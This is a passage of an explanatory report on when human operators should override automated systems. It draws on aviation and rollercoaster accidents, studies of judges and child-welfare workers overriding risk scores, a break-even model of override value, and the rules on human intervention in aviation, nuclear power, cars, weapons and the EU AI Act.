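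China Airlines flight 140 is harder to classify. On 26 April 1994, the first officer was flying an Airbus A300 by hand towards Nagoya, Japan, when he accidentally triggered the lever for go-around mode, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs. The captain told him to cancel the mode, but he failed to. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which followed the selected mode and raised the nose. The first officer pushed the control column forward to continue the approach.

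The autopilot responded by tilting the stabiliser further nose-up, from about 5 degrees to more than 12. When the captain took over and the engines went to high thrust, the nose rose so steeply that the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board. The reverse happened in the 737 MAX accidents, where an automatic system trimmed the nose down while pilots pulled up.

By the standard used here, an action is right only if it suits the situation. The climb met that standard at first, but continuing to trim against a pilot who was pushing hard on the column did not. One can argue that the machine was right because it was carrying out a valid command, and a go-around is a safe manoeuvre that would have taken the aircraft away from the ground if the crew had let it continue. But the crew had not meant to give that command and were entitled to land.

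In their 1996 report, the Japanese investigators listed both crew actions and design among the causes. A firm push on the column disconnects the autopilot on some other airliners, but on this A300 it did not do so in go-around mode. After similar incidents, Airbus had recommended but not required a modification to change this, and China Airlines had not yet fitted it. The danger came from the crew and the autopilot working against each other, so the accident fits neither error cell of the earlier table. The aircraft would probably have been safe if the crew had let the autopilot climb, or if they had disconnected it early and trimmed the nose back down.

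### Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two equipped aircraft get too close, it first warns both crews of traffic and then issues each a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction to climb, descend or adjust vertical speed. The two computers coordinate, so if one crew gets "climb" the other gets "descend". TCAS does not move the controls, so a pilot overrides it by flying the other way.

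On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. They had been at the same altitude, under the control of a centre in Zurich. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German air accident investigator.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
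|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS traffic warning | TCAS traffic warning |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend | – |
| 21:34:56 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS issues "climb" | TCAS issues "descend" |
| 21:34:58 | Descending | Crew starts to descend |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | Descending |
| 21:35:10 | Descending | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | Descending |
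| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

The Tupolev's commanding pilot, an instructor, was already descending on the controller's instruction when TCAS issued its "climb" advisory. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out the conflict by saying "It says climb", but the instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then cut the discussion short by repeating his instruction. He also said the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left, so the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky.

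The Tupolev's descent would probably have avoided the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. The BFU thought the Tupolev's instructor may not have known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite advisory. If he didn't, he had reason to follow the controller, who could see both aircraft on radar, over the conflicting TCAS advisory. But the controller did not know that TCAS had intervened. He was working alone at two workstations, had noticed the conflict late, and turned to another aircraft once he saw the Tupolev descending. TCAS can reverse its advisories in some conflicts, but the two aircraft descended so closely together that they never met the conditions for a reversal.

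The written guidance was contradictory. One passage in the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but others described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, and a table labelled the advisories as recommendations. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "back-up" to controllers. The pilots had attended a TCAS course but had never practised responding to an advisory in a simulator, and Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights. BFU named the descent against the advisory as an immediate cause of the collision and the contradictory rules as a systemic cause. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the UN's aviation agency changed its rules in November 2003 so that an advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction.

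### How often pilots go against collision advisories

Clearer rules did not end the problem. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, used a year of radar recordings to check how pilots responded to advisories. *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) concluded that pilots often fly them incorrectly. *What's Going On Up There?*, a shorter article by Drozdowski and Michalski on the same nine million flight hours, reports that pilots followed only 38 per cent of advisories. In 58 per cent of cases they either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international controllers' federation, IFATCA, puts the opposite responses alone at 34 per cent, which leaves about 24 per cent in which pilots did too little or nothing.

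Delay may explain part of this. TCAS allows a pilot about 5 seconds to start responding. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, when the "climb" advisory sounds. A pilot who then accelerates upward at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, needs another 3 seconds just to stop descending. Eight seconds after the advisory, her correct response could still look like no response, or the wrong one. Compliance was markedly better by 12 seconds, but pilots were still failing to follow almost a third of the advisories correctly.

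FlightGlobal reports that compliance with advisories to climb or descend never exceeded 30 per cent, however long the advisory lasted, so delay does not explain all of the noncompliance. About half the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, even with a generous margin, and opposite responses reached 22 per cent.

These percentages do not measure how often pilots were wrong to override, because a pilot with the other aircraft clearly in sight may have lost nothing by ignoring the advisory. EUROCONTROL said its study could not determine directly whether the incorrect responses made flying less safe, and *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that the study did not look into the reasons for them. Gaps in training are a possible reason. A separate *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots practise the more demanding advisories, in which the aircraft must cross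 the other's altitude, only about 30 per cent of the time. But only about 5 per cent of pilots who had not followed an advisory reported no TCAS training in the past five years, so a complete lack of recent training can explain few of the cases.

### The Smiler

The Smiler, a rollercoaster at the English amusement park Alton Towers, runs several trains at once. Its control system divides the track into blocks and stops a train before it enters a block that another train occupies. On 2 June 2015, the system correctly stopped a train carrying 16 people. Engineers overrode the stop, and the train hit an empty one. Two young women each lost part of a leg.

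*Regina (HSE) v Merlin Attractions Operations Limited* (Chambers, 2016), by the judge who sentenced the operating company, describes how this happened. Four trains were running that day when engineers came to fix a fault. They repaired it and also added a fifth train, and a second team came to help. They sent an empty train round to test the track, but it stalled, probably because of the wind, and they had to move it by hand. A second empty train failed to complete a loop and rolled back into a dip in the track. A train with passengers then set off, and the control system stopped it short of the occupied block.

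The engineers thought this stop was left over from the fault they had just repaired. They could see four trains in the station and did not realise there were now five, so they believed the track was clear. Cameras covered most of the track, and the engineers would have seen the stationary train if they had checked the screens in the control room. No written procedure required them to check, and no single person was in charge of declaring the track safe.

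The engineers also felt pressure to get the ride running again, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which prosecuted the company. The Week's *Alton Towers owner fined 'record' £5m over Smiler crash* quotes the HSE as saying that managers had set targets for ride downtime and linked bonuses to them. Such bonuses make every stop look like a loss, even a correct one. There is no proof that they influenced this decision, and the false belief that the track was clear would be enough to explain it.

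The company argued that engineers rarely reset a block. Chambers did not accept this, partly because trains had stalled twice in the wind that day, and noted that the company had supplied no full record of past resets. Without that record, nobody can say how often engineers had cleared a stop without harm, or how much they had come to expect false stops as a result.

### Is "operator error" the right name?

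The Smiler's owner suggested soon after the crash that human error had caused it. Chambers rejected this and found that the underlying fault was the lack of a proper system of work, "not that of individual engineers doing their best within a flawed system". The HSE had found nothing wrong with the track, the trains or the control system, according to WiredGov's *Alton Towers’ owners fined £5million over Smiler crash*. If investigators had looked only for broken equipment, they would have had no cause to point to except the engineers.

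One way to test the label is to ask whether other trained people in the same position would probably have done the same. At Three Mile Island they would have, since the crew at Davis-Besse already had. Any crew on duty would have faced the same misleading valve light and the same rule about the pressuriser. The Überlingen crew's choice also looks less like a personal failing given that many European pilots still go against advisories years after the rules became clear, although few of them will have had a controller urging them to do so.

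The *Vincennes* is a more mixed case. The captain of the *Sides* reached the right conclusion with weaker equipment, so the correct judgement was possible. But he was not in a gunfight, and nobody was shouting to him that the aircraft was diving. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs also recommended changes to the displays, including a way to show on the large shared screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The adviser who failed to check the altitude made an error by any ordinary standard, but a better display might have kept it from affecting the outcome.

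An override is often correctly called an operator error, but if the organisation responds by replacing or retraining one person and leaves the display, the procedure or the incentive unchanged, it may do little to prevent another. After the crash, the Smiler's owner installed a device that detects when a train has failed to complete a block, which some of its other rides already had.

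## Do human overrides do more good than harm?

Accident reports show that people have died both when operators failed to override a machine and when they overrode it but should not have. These reports are not enough to determine whether a machine would do better if nobody could override it, because that depends on how often the machine errs, how often operators catch its errors, how often they override a correct action, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

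### The break-even condition

Let q be the share of the machine's actions that are wrong. The operator catches a share d of these errors (1 − m in the earlier notation) and overrides a share w of the correct actions. As before, M is the cost of letting a wrong action stand and B is the cost of stopping a correct one. Compared with a machine that nobody can override, she saves M whenever she catches an error and loses B whenever she stops a correct action. Her average net benefit per action is

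q × d × M − (1 − q) × w × B

which is positive when

M / B > [(1 − q) × w] / (q × d).

Suppose the machine errs once in 1,000 actions, and the operator catches 90 per cent of its errors and overrides only 1 per cent of its correct actions. The machine performs 999 correct actions for every wrong one, so the operator has far more chances to make a wrong override than a right one. The table compares this machine with one that errs once in 20 actions, with the same operator.

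| Per million actions | Machine errs once in 1,000 | Machine errs once in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors she catches | 900 | 45,000 |
| Errors she misses | 100 | 5,000 |
| Correct actions she overrides | 9,990 | 9,500 |
| Share of her overrides that are right | 8% | 83% |
| Break-even value of M / B | 11.1 | 0.21 |

Letting her override the better machine does more good than harm only if a missed error is over 11 times as harmful as a wrong override. Letting her override the worse one does more good than harm even if a wrong override is four times as harmful as a missed error. If a missed error is five times as harmful as a wrong override, she does more harm than good with the better machine and a great deal of good with the worse one.

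Her overrides do more good than harm when the share that are right exceeds B / (B + M). This is the earlier rule for a single decision, applied to all of them together.

### Why a good operator can make a good machine worse

As a machine improves, its operator has fewer errors to catch but about as many chances to override a correct action. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a wrong override, the operator in the example does more harm than good once the machine errs less than about once in 450 actions.

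If she caught every error, the break-even ratio for the better machine would fall only from 11.1 to 10. Halving her wrong overrides would cut the ratio in half.

She could achieve this by demanding stronger evidence before she intervenes, though she would then miss more errors. Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of this trade-off if the evidence she sees follows one bell curve when the machine is right and another, equally wide, when it is wrong. If she overrode only 0.1 per cent of correct actions, she would still catch about 70 per cent of errors, and the break-even ratio would fall to 1.4.

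An operator who always chose the best threshold would never make things worse, apart from the cost of employing her, because she could leave the machine alone. Operators do harm when they override a good machine as readily as a poor one. But the right threshold is hard to choose without knowing how often the machine errs, and someone who sees one error in 1,000 actions has little evidence of that. Rare errors can also be easier to miss, as they were in the visual search experiments. If the operator's catch rate fell to 60 per cent and nothing else changed, the break-even ratio would rise to almost 17. People who expect few errors may also make fewer wrong overrides, which would partly offset that rise.

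### Person or automatic device?

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, analysed the related choice of whether a person or an automatic device should detect a failure. Their method compares the expected value of each option, calculated from the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the benefits of right decisions, the harm from wrong ones, and the prior probability of a failure.

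In the notation used here, let q be the probability of a failure, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, with H for the human and A for the automatic device. The human is the better choice when

q × (m_H − m_A) × M + (1 − q) × (f_H − f_A) × B < 0.

If one of them has fewer misses and fewer false alarms, it is better no matter how harmful each kind of error is. The override condition above is the special case in which the "device" does nothing, so it misses every failure and never gives a false alarm.

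Suppose an automatic shutdown system misses 1 per cent of failures and shuts the plant down needlessly in 0.5 per cent of normal hours, while a human operator misses 10 per cent and shuts it down needlessly in 0.1 per cent. If a failure occurs in one hour in 1,000, the automatic system is better only when a missed failure does more than 44 times as much harm as a needless shutdown. If failures occur in one hour in 20, it is better even when the two mistakes do equal harm.

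The method assumes that the costs and the probability of failure do not depend on who responds, which is not always true. Bainbridge's fault-hiding controller made the failure harder for the person to detect. The costs that a decision-maker feels can also change. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, US bail judges made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more often in marginal cases. This is consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm had recommended it.

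The error rates must also apply to the conditions in which the person or device will work. A correct response that comes too late is a miss, so a person's miss rate in a laboratory without time pressure does little to predict the miss rate of a driver with 5 seconds to act.

### Judges who override risk scores

Field studies of override quality have to estimate what would have happened if the person had followed the machine. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) did this for 62 bail judges who handled 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date and of being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations, detaining 12 per cent of the defendants recommended for release and releasing 54 per cent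 of those recommended for detention.

Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have misbehaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases indicated well how that whole group would behave. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from such cases to estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm alone had chosen whom to release.

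They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who ranked defendants by risk in the same way as the algorithm, but detained more people than it recommended, would score the same as the algorithm. This also avoids having to decide how much misconduct would justify detaining one more person.

Overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10 per cent, or about six judges, did better, but the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify those six reliably.

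The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on the measures it used. They seemed to differ in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the evidence on this other information as suggestive and notes the small number of judges.

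Judges could also look unskilled because they cared about something other than misconduct. But the law in this city required them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. Both facts make other aims a less likely explanation, though they do not rule them out for every judge.

### Child-welfare workers who override risk scores

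Evidence from child protection is more favourable to human discretion. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that displays a risk score from 1 to 20 and flags some of the highest-risk cases. A worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged case uninvestigated.

The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores, mainly because database queries had returned zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers had seen on 11,802 reports with the scores they should have seen. Workers overrode 34 per cent of all flags by not investigating the case, and 43 per cent of the flags that the tool should not have raised.

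The workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. The county offered the family services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. This suggests that the workers had recognised real risk.

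The workers could still consult the original records, which often contained the information the tool had lost. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought both facts had helped, and questioned whether workers who started later would do as well.

The fault did not affect cases at random, so some of the difference may reflect the kinds of cases it affected. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a reanalysis by the same researchers, controlled for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Workers were still more likely to investigate cases with scores that were too low, but they also tended slightly to follow wrong flags when overriding one required a supervisor's approval. In both analyses, a "wrong" score is one that differs from the score the tool should have calculated, and even a correctly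 calculated score could misjudge the risk to a child.

A randomised trial of a similar tool gives stronger evidence, though mostly on a different question. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of child-protection workers access to risk scores for a random selection of reported families (N = 4,681). Access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21 per cent without changing the overall share of families that the teams investigated. The teams did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores.

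The trial therefore shows that the tool improved the workers' decisions. Showing that the workers improved on the tool would have required letting the algorithm alone decide for some families, which was neither legal nor practical. The researchers instead estimated how the algorithm would have performed alone, and concluded that workers with the tool would probably have done better. Unlike the 21 per cent figure, that conclusion depends on modelling assumptions.

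Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, examined what workers say when they disagree with a score. They analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where workers discussed 207 reports, in some cases with access to a risk score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but discounted those that conflicted with their own assessment, often because they thought the algorithm relied too much on a family's history. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. Workers who discount a score because it conflicts with their own view will override good scores as well as bad ones, but the transcripts cannot show how often they were right.

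### When the person knows something the machine does not

People often have information the machine lacks, which is one argument for letting them override it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a randomised trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University, which estimated that about two thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context outside the algorithm.

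But extra information improves decisions only if the person uses it well. Any improvement will appear in the break-even calculation as a higher catch rate or fewer wrong overrides. All the bail judges had information that the algorithm did not use, and most of them would have made better decisions without it.

People may also have a different goal from the machine. The tool in Grimon and Mills's trial predicted whether a child would enter foster care, while the workers had to decide whether an investigation would help. A worker could accept that a child was at high risk and still reasonably decide that another visit would achieve nothing. Counting this as a wrong override would penalise her for making the decision her job required. This defence applies less to bail judges, because the law gave them nearly the same goal as the algorithm.

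### From decision aids to real-time control

These studies concern decision aids, which recommend an action but do not carry it out. A judge has to decide either way, whereas an autopilot keeps flying if the pilot does nothing. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the child-protection teams discussed each case in a meeting. Nobody had to notice a silent failure or reach a control within seconds. The studies therefore test how well people diagnose an error and decide what to do about it, but not most of the other steps in a correct override.

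Judges and drivers also make different kinds of judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that predicting someone's behaviour involves uncertainty that no expert can remove, whereas a diagnosis has an answer that a person could in principle know at the time. A driver may be much better at seeing that her car is heading for a barrier than a judge is at predicting whether a stranger will return to court, but she also has much less time. The share of judges who did worse than an algorithm, 90 per cent, therefore can't be used to estimate the share of drivers or pilots who would do worse than an autopilot.

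The harm from a wrong override also varies more in real-time control. Stopping a rollercoaster unnecessarily causes a delay, while restarting one that has stopped correctly can cause a collision. A single value of B for both would be misleading, so a designer should calculate the break-even condition separately for each kind of override.

The better and worse judges overrode at similar rates, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of their quality. This finding probably applies beyond judges. A low rate of takeovers in a fleet of automated cars, for example, could mean that the cars rarely err or that the drivers rarely notice errors.

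### Rare catastrophes

Average rates can also hide the most harmful error. Suppose that in a million actions the more reliable machine makes 999 errors that each do as much harm as a wrong override, and one that does 100,000 times as much. The average error then does about 101 times as much harm as a wrong override, far above the break-even ratio of 11, so the operator seems well worth having.

But suppose she catches 90 per cent of the minor errors and has only a 5 per cent chance of catching the catastrophic one, perhaps because it develops too quickly. Taking the cost of a wrong override as the unit, her expected saving is

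0.9 × 999 + 0.05 × 100,000 ≈ 5,900

while her wrong overrides cost 9,990. She does more harm than good even though she catches about 90 per cent of all errors. If she also had a 90 per cent chance of catching the catastrophic one, she would save about 90,900.

The calculation can therefore allow for catastrophes if it weights each error by how much harm it would do. The numbers are hard to find, because few operators will ever face the worst error, and their record on minor ones may be a poor guide. The possibility of a catastrophe does not automatically favour human control, since at Three Mile Island the operators' wrong override turned a minor incident into a major accident. Someone who cannot accept even a small chance of a particular loss may reject expected value as the criterion, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss alternatives.

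### Errors that come in clusters

A machine that errs once in 1,000 actions overall may make all its errors in a few conditions. Suppose a car's automation takes 2 per cent of its actions in snow, where it errs once in 20 actions, and never errs in other weather. If the driver catches 90 per cent of errors and overrides 1 per cent of correct actions in all weather, 83 per cent of her overrides in snow will be right, and all her overrides in other weather will be wrong. Letting her override does more good than harm in snow, under almost any plausible estimate of the harm from machine errors and wrong overrides, but does only harm in other weather.

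She can take advantage of this only if she knows when the machine has become unreliable. She can easily see snow but may not notice a badly calibrated sensor. Tan et al. describe automation that becomes less reliable without any signal, so operators have to infer the change from occasional errors while they continue their task.

Conditions that cause a machine to make mistakes can also cause a person to make them. Heavy snow may hide a pedestrian from both the car's camera and the driver, so the driver's 90 per cent catch rate from easier conditions would not apply. *Systems with Human Monitors* models this by giving a person and an automatic monitor noisy, partly correlated data. It finds that their joint performance depends heavily on how well the person's monitoring strategy fits the alarm threshold, and that the usual practice of choosing the best threshold for the automatic monitor alone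 is not optimal.

### Accidents that never happened

Accident investigations mostly leave out drivers who intervened in time, so they may understate the value of human control. But most wrong overrides also go unrecorded, because they cause only a short delay or no harm. A driver who brakes for a hazard the car was about to avoid may believe she prevented a crash. The missing records could therefore make human override look either worse or better than it is.

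The bail study shows that a record of outcomes may not be enough to judge whether overrides help. When Angelova and colleagues ignored the near-random assignment of cases, and assumed only that the detained defendants might all have misbehaved or all have behaved well if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. An airline or car maker with a complete log of overrides and accidents would face the same problem unless it could also estimate what the machine would have done without the override.

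## What do rules and standards assume about human intervention?

The break-even calculation needs error rates, which regulators rarely have when they decide whether to approve a new aircraft, reactor or car. They must still decide how much its safety case, the documented argument that it is safe enough, may rely on a person to step in. Some rules state how many seconds or minutes the person will need, and others require trials with real operators. Many require only that the person has a working control.

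### Autopilot failures

The US federal regulation *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329* requires a quick-disengagement control for the autopilot on each pilot's control wheel. It also assumes that a pilot will start to correct a malfunction "within a reasonable period of time". Under the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), a manufacturer should normally allow at least 1 second for a pilot to recognise a sudden autopilot failure. The guidance then adds a reaction time of 3 seconds in climb, cruise, descent or holding, 1 second in manoeuvring flight or on approach, and none in the last moments of a landing.

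These figures specify how long a test pilot waits before recovering the aircraft after engineers trigger a failure at the most critical weight, speed and altitude. The aircraft passes if the recovery needs no dangerous manoeuvre or excessive force. The test measures what the aircraft does during a 3-second delay, but not whether airline pilots would respond that quickly.

The FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1965) justifies the 3-second delay on the grounds that earlier certification programmes had accepted it, and cites no measurements of pilots. It calls the delays reasonable because operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and the autopilot at all times. People do this kind of monitoring badly when a machine seldom fails.

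The reaction time also starts only when the pilot recognises the failure. According to the 2014 guidance, if a failure develops slowly and no alert sounds, an aircraft in cruise may roll unnoticed "for a significant period of time". Manufacturers have to agree with the FAA on what counts as recognition in such cases.

Few measurements of pilots' response times have been published, partly because manufacturers treat theirs as proprietary. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a review for the FAA, describes simulator studies from the early 1980s in which pilots needed 2 to 3 seconds to detect an urgent alert, 5 to 6 seconds to decide what to do and 1 to 2 seconds to start doing it. The total of 8 to 11 seconds is at least twice the 4 seconds the guidance allows for a sudden failure in cruise.

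The comparison is not quite fair, because a pilot can feel a sudden pitch or roll but has to read and interpret a message. The difference could still matter a great deal. An aircraft that accelerates downwards at a steady 1 m/s² after a failure drops 8 metres in 4 seconds and about 60 metres in 11.

Response times also depend heavily on what the pilot expects. In one collision-avoidance study that Cardosi and colleagues cite, pilots who had 40 seconds of warning about the other aircraft responded to the advisory in less than 2 seconds on average. In another simulator study, the automation unexpectedly levelled off the aircraft during a descent. Only 7 of 16 pilots worked out why and reduced speed, taking 18 seconds on average. When a display showed the conflict between the pilots' settings and the automation, all of them responded correctly.

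### Changes after the 737 MAX

Boeing relied on FAA guidance when it assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within 3 seconds. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods for validating such assumptions, and then re-examine the assumptions its guidance allowed. A special committee on certification also urged the FAA to have manufacturers analyse multiple failures and to check their assumptions against feedback from airlines. The FAA (2022) replied that it would evaluate its existing rules and policy.

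Progress on the assumed response times has been slow. In 2024, Cardosi and colleagues still listed the assessment of manufacturers' assumptions about response times as a research gap. The FAA later aimed to revise its guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*.

The FAA boards that decide what training a new airliner requires must now include airline pilots with varying levels of experience, from both US and foreign carriers, according to FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. Some board members whom Cardosi and colleagues interviewed objected to using foreign pilots. The FAA does not control these pilots' training, so if they fail a test, it is hard to tell whether the aircraft is at fault.

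An aircraft sold worldwide has to suit pilots with a wide range of training, and both crews who died in the 737 MAX worked for foreign airlines. Leaving some of these pilots out of evaluations makes the results easier to interpret but less relevant. The evaluations are also small, typically using two or three crews besides the FAA's own pilots. If one crew in ten would fail, three crews would all pass 73 per cent of the time.

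### Nuclear power: time available and time required

Nuclear regulators ask for a comparison of two times before a safety analysis may rely on, or "credit", an operator's action. The time available runs from the start of the event to the point at which the action would come too late, and engineers calculate it from the physics of the plant. The time required covers noticing the alarm, diagnosing the event, finding the procedure and operating the controls. The action is creditable only if

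time required + margin ≤ time available.

As with a driver's takeover, the time needed for the action must fit within the time available, but here the plant must have evidence of the time needed. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approach, the plant first estimates this time by analyzing the task. Licensed crews then perform the action in a full control-room simulator, and the plant compares their times with the estimate and with the time available.

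If an action must happen within 40 minutes and the slowest crew takes 14, the margin is 26 minutes. NRC guidance on manual backups for digital safety systems has treated a margin of less than 30 minutes as a reason for closer review.

Some countries also set a minimum period in which the plant must not need its operators. Britain's nuclear regulator expects a power reactor's safety systems to work without operator action for about 30 minutes, and Germany has long applied the same period. Any action needed sooner must be automatic. The 30-minute period is a convention that allows time for confusion, and nobody has measured it as a limit of human performance. However, the NRC sponsored simulator experiments in the early 1980s to measure how long operators needed for safety-related actions, and compared the results with response times in real events.

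A 30-minute rule makes early action by operators unnecessary but does not prevent it, so it protects better against operators who do too little than against those who do too much. At Three Mile Island, cooling started automatically, and an operator cut it back less than five minutes into the accident.

The comparison of times also works only for events that someone has analysed. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a research report for the NRC, gives unforeseen events as one of the main reasons for keeping operators in highly automated plants. But nobody has calculated the time available for such events or rehearsed the response to them.

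### Cars: how many drivers can cope

ISO 26262 is an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars. For each malfunction that could cause harm, the manufacturer rates how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily drivers or other people on the road could avoid it, which is called controllability. Together, the three ratings determine how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the system, from ordinary quality management through levels A to D.

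| Controllability class | Share of people able to avoid harm | Rigour required for a severe hazard in common driving situations |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nearly everyone, in general | Ordinary quality management |
| C1 | At least 99% | Level B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | Level C |
| C3 | Less than 90% | Level D |

A modest change in assumptions can move a hazard into another class. In the earlier braking example, 7.6 per cent of drivers responded too late to stop. If a malfunction caused that emergency and every late driver came to harm, the hazard would be in C2. Adding 1 second for surprise raised the share of late drivers to 16 per cent, which would put the hazard in C3. With a 10-second warning, 0.9 per cent were late, which would put it in C1.

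The manufacturer can base the controllability class on expert judgement, existing data or trials with drivers, although a trial needs a large sample to demonstrate 99 per cent controllability. Optimistic assumptions about drivers reduce the rigour required of the engineering. Boeing's assumptions about pilots had the same effect on its analysis of MCAS.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the limits of a system's performance, such as when a camera works as designed but fails to recognise an overturned lorry.

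### Cars: the UN regulations

UN vehicle regulations apply in the European Union, Britain, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States. UN Regulation 79, on steering, caps the force a driver needs to override automatic lane-keeping at 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a 5-kilogram weight, which an inspector can check with a gauge. The limit ensures that nearly any driver is strong enough to turn the wheel, but it doesn't address whether she will decide to do so in time.

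Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to give a warning after the driver has looked away for at most about 5 seconds. Ford's software in the San Antonio crash used a similar threshold and classed the driver as attentive, although his looks at the road were very short. How well such a rule works depends on how the car counts brief looks back at the road.

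Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane and let the driver do something else. When the car signals the driver to take over, it must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop. Drivers in the non-urgent experiments sometimes needed more than 25 seconds, so some will not respond in time. The regulation allows for this by requiring the car to stop safely if nobody takes over.

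The regulation does not rely on the driver to respond to sudden events. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid every collision that an attentive human driver could avoid. One benchmark for this is a modelled human driver who takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, drafted for a vote in June 2026, would require manufacturers to support a safety case with evidence from tests and from cars in use.

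### Weapons: judgement without a number

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued the directive in 2012 and kept that wording when it revised it in January 2023. The directive does not define "appropriate" or set a minimum decision time or maximum error rate.

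The United States chose the word "judgment" over "control". Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's argument that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every recommended strike has control of the weapon but exercises little judgment. On this view, a commander may exercise more judgment by deciding carefully where, when and against what to use an automatic weapon than by approving each shot.

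The argument is sound but incomplete. The Patriot crews' experience supports it, since they could physically withhold fire but had little chance to judge whether the system's labels were right. But making the judgement earlier does not remove the need to stop a weapon that goes wrong afterwards, when the commander's assumptions no longer hold.

The directive requires systems to be designed with clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate their functions, and an interface those operators can readily understand. The 2023 version also includes the department's ethical principle that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed AI system that behaves in unintended ways. Before fielding a weapon, the military has to test it under realistic conditions and train its operators, but the directive lets the people running each programme decide what counts as passing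 the tests.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials. Some defensive systems are exempt if operators supervise them and they intercept attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. This exception is reasonable if slower human decisions would let missiles through, but it relaxes the review for systems whose supervisors have the least time to intervene.

### The EU AI Act

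Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the act calls automation bias;
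- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

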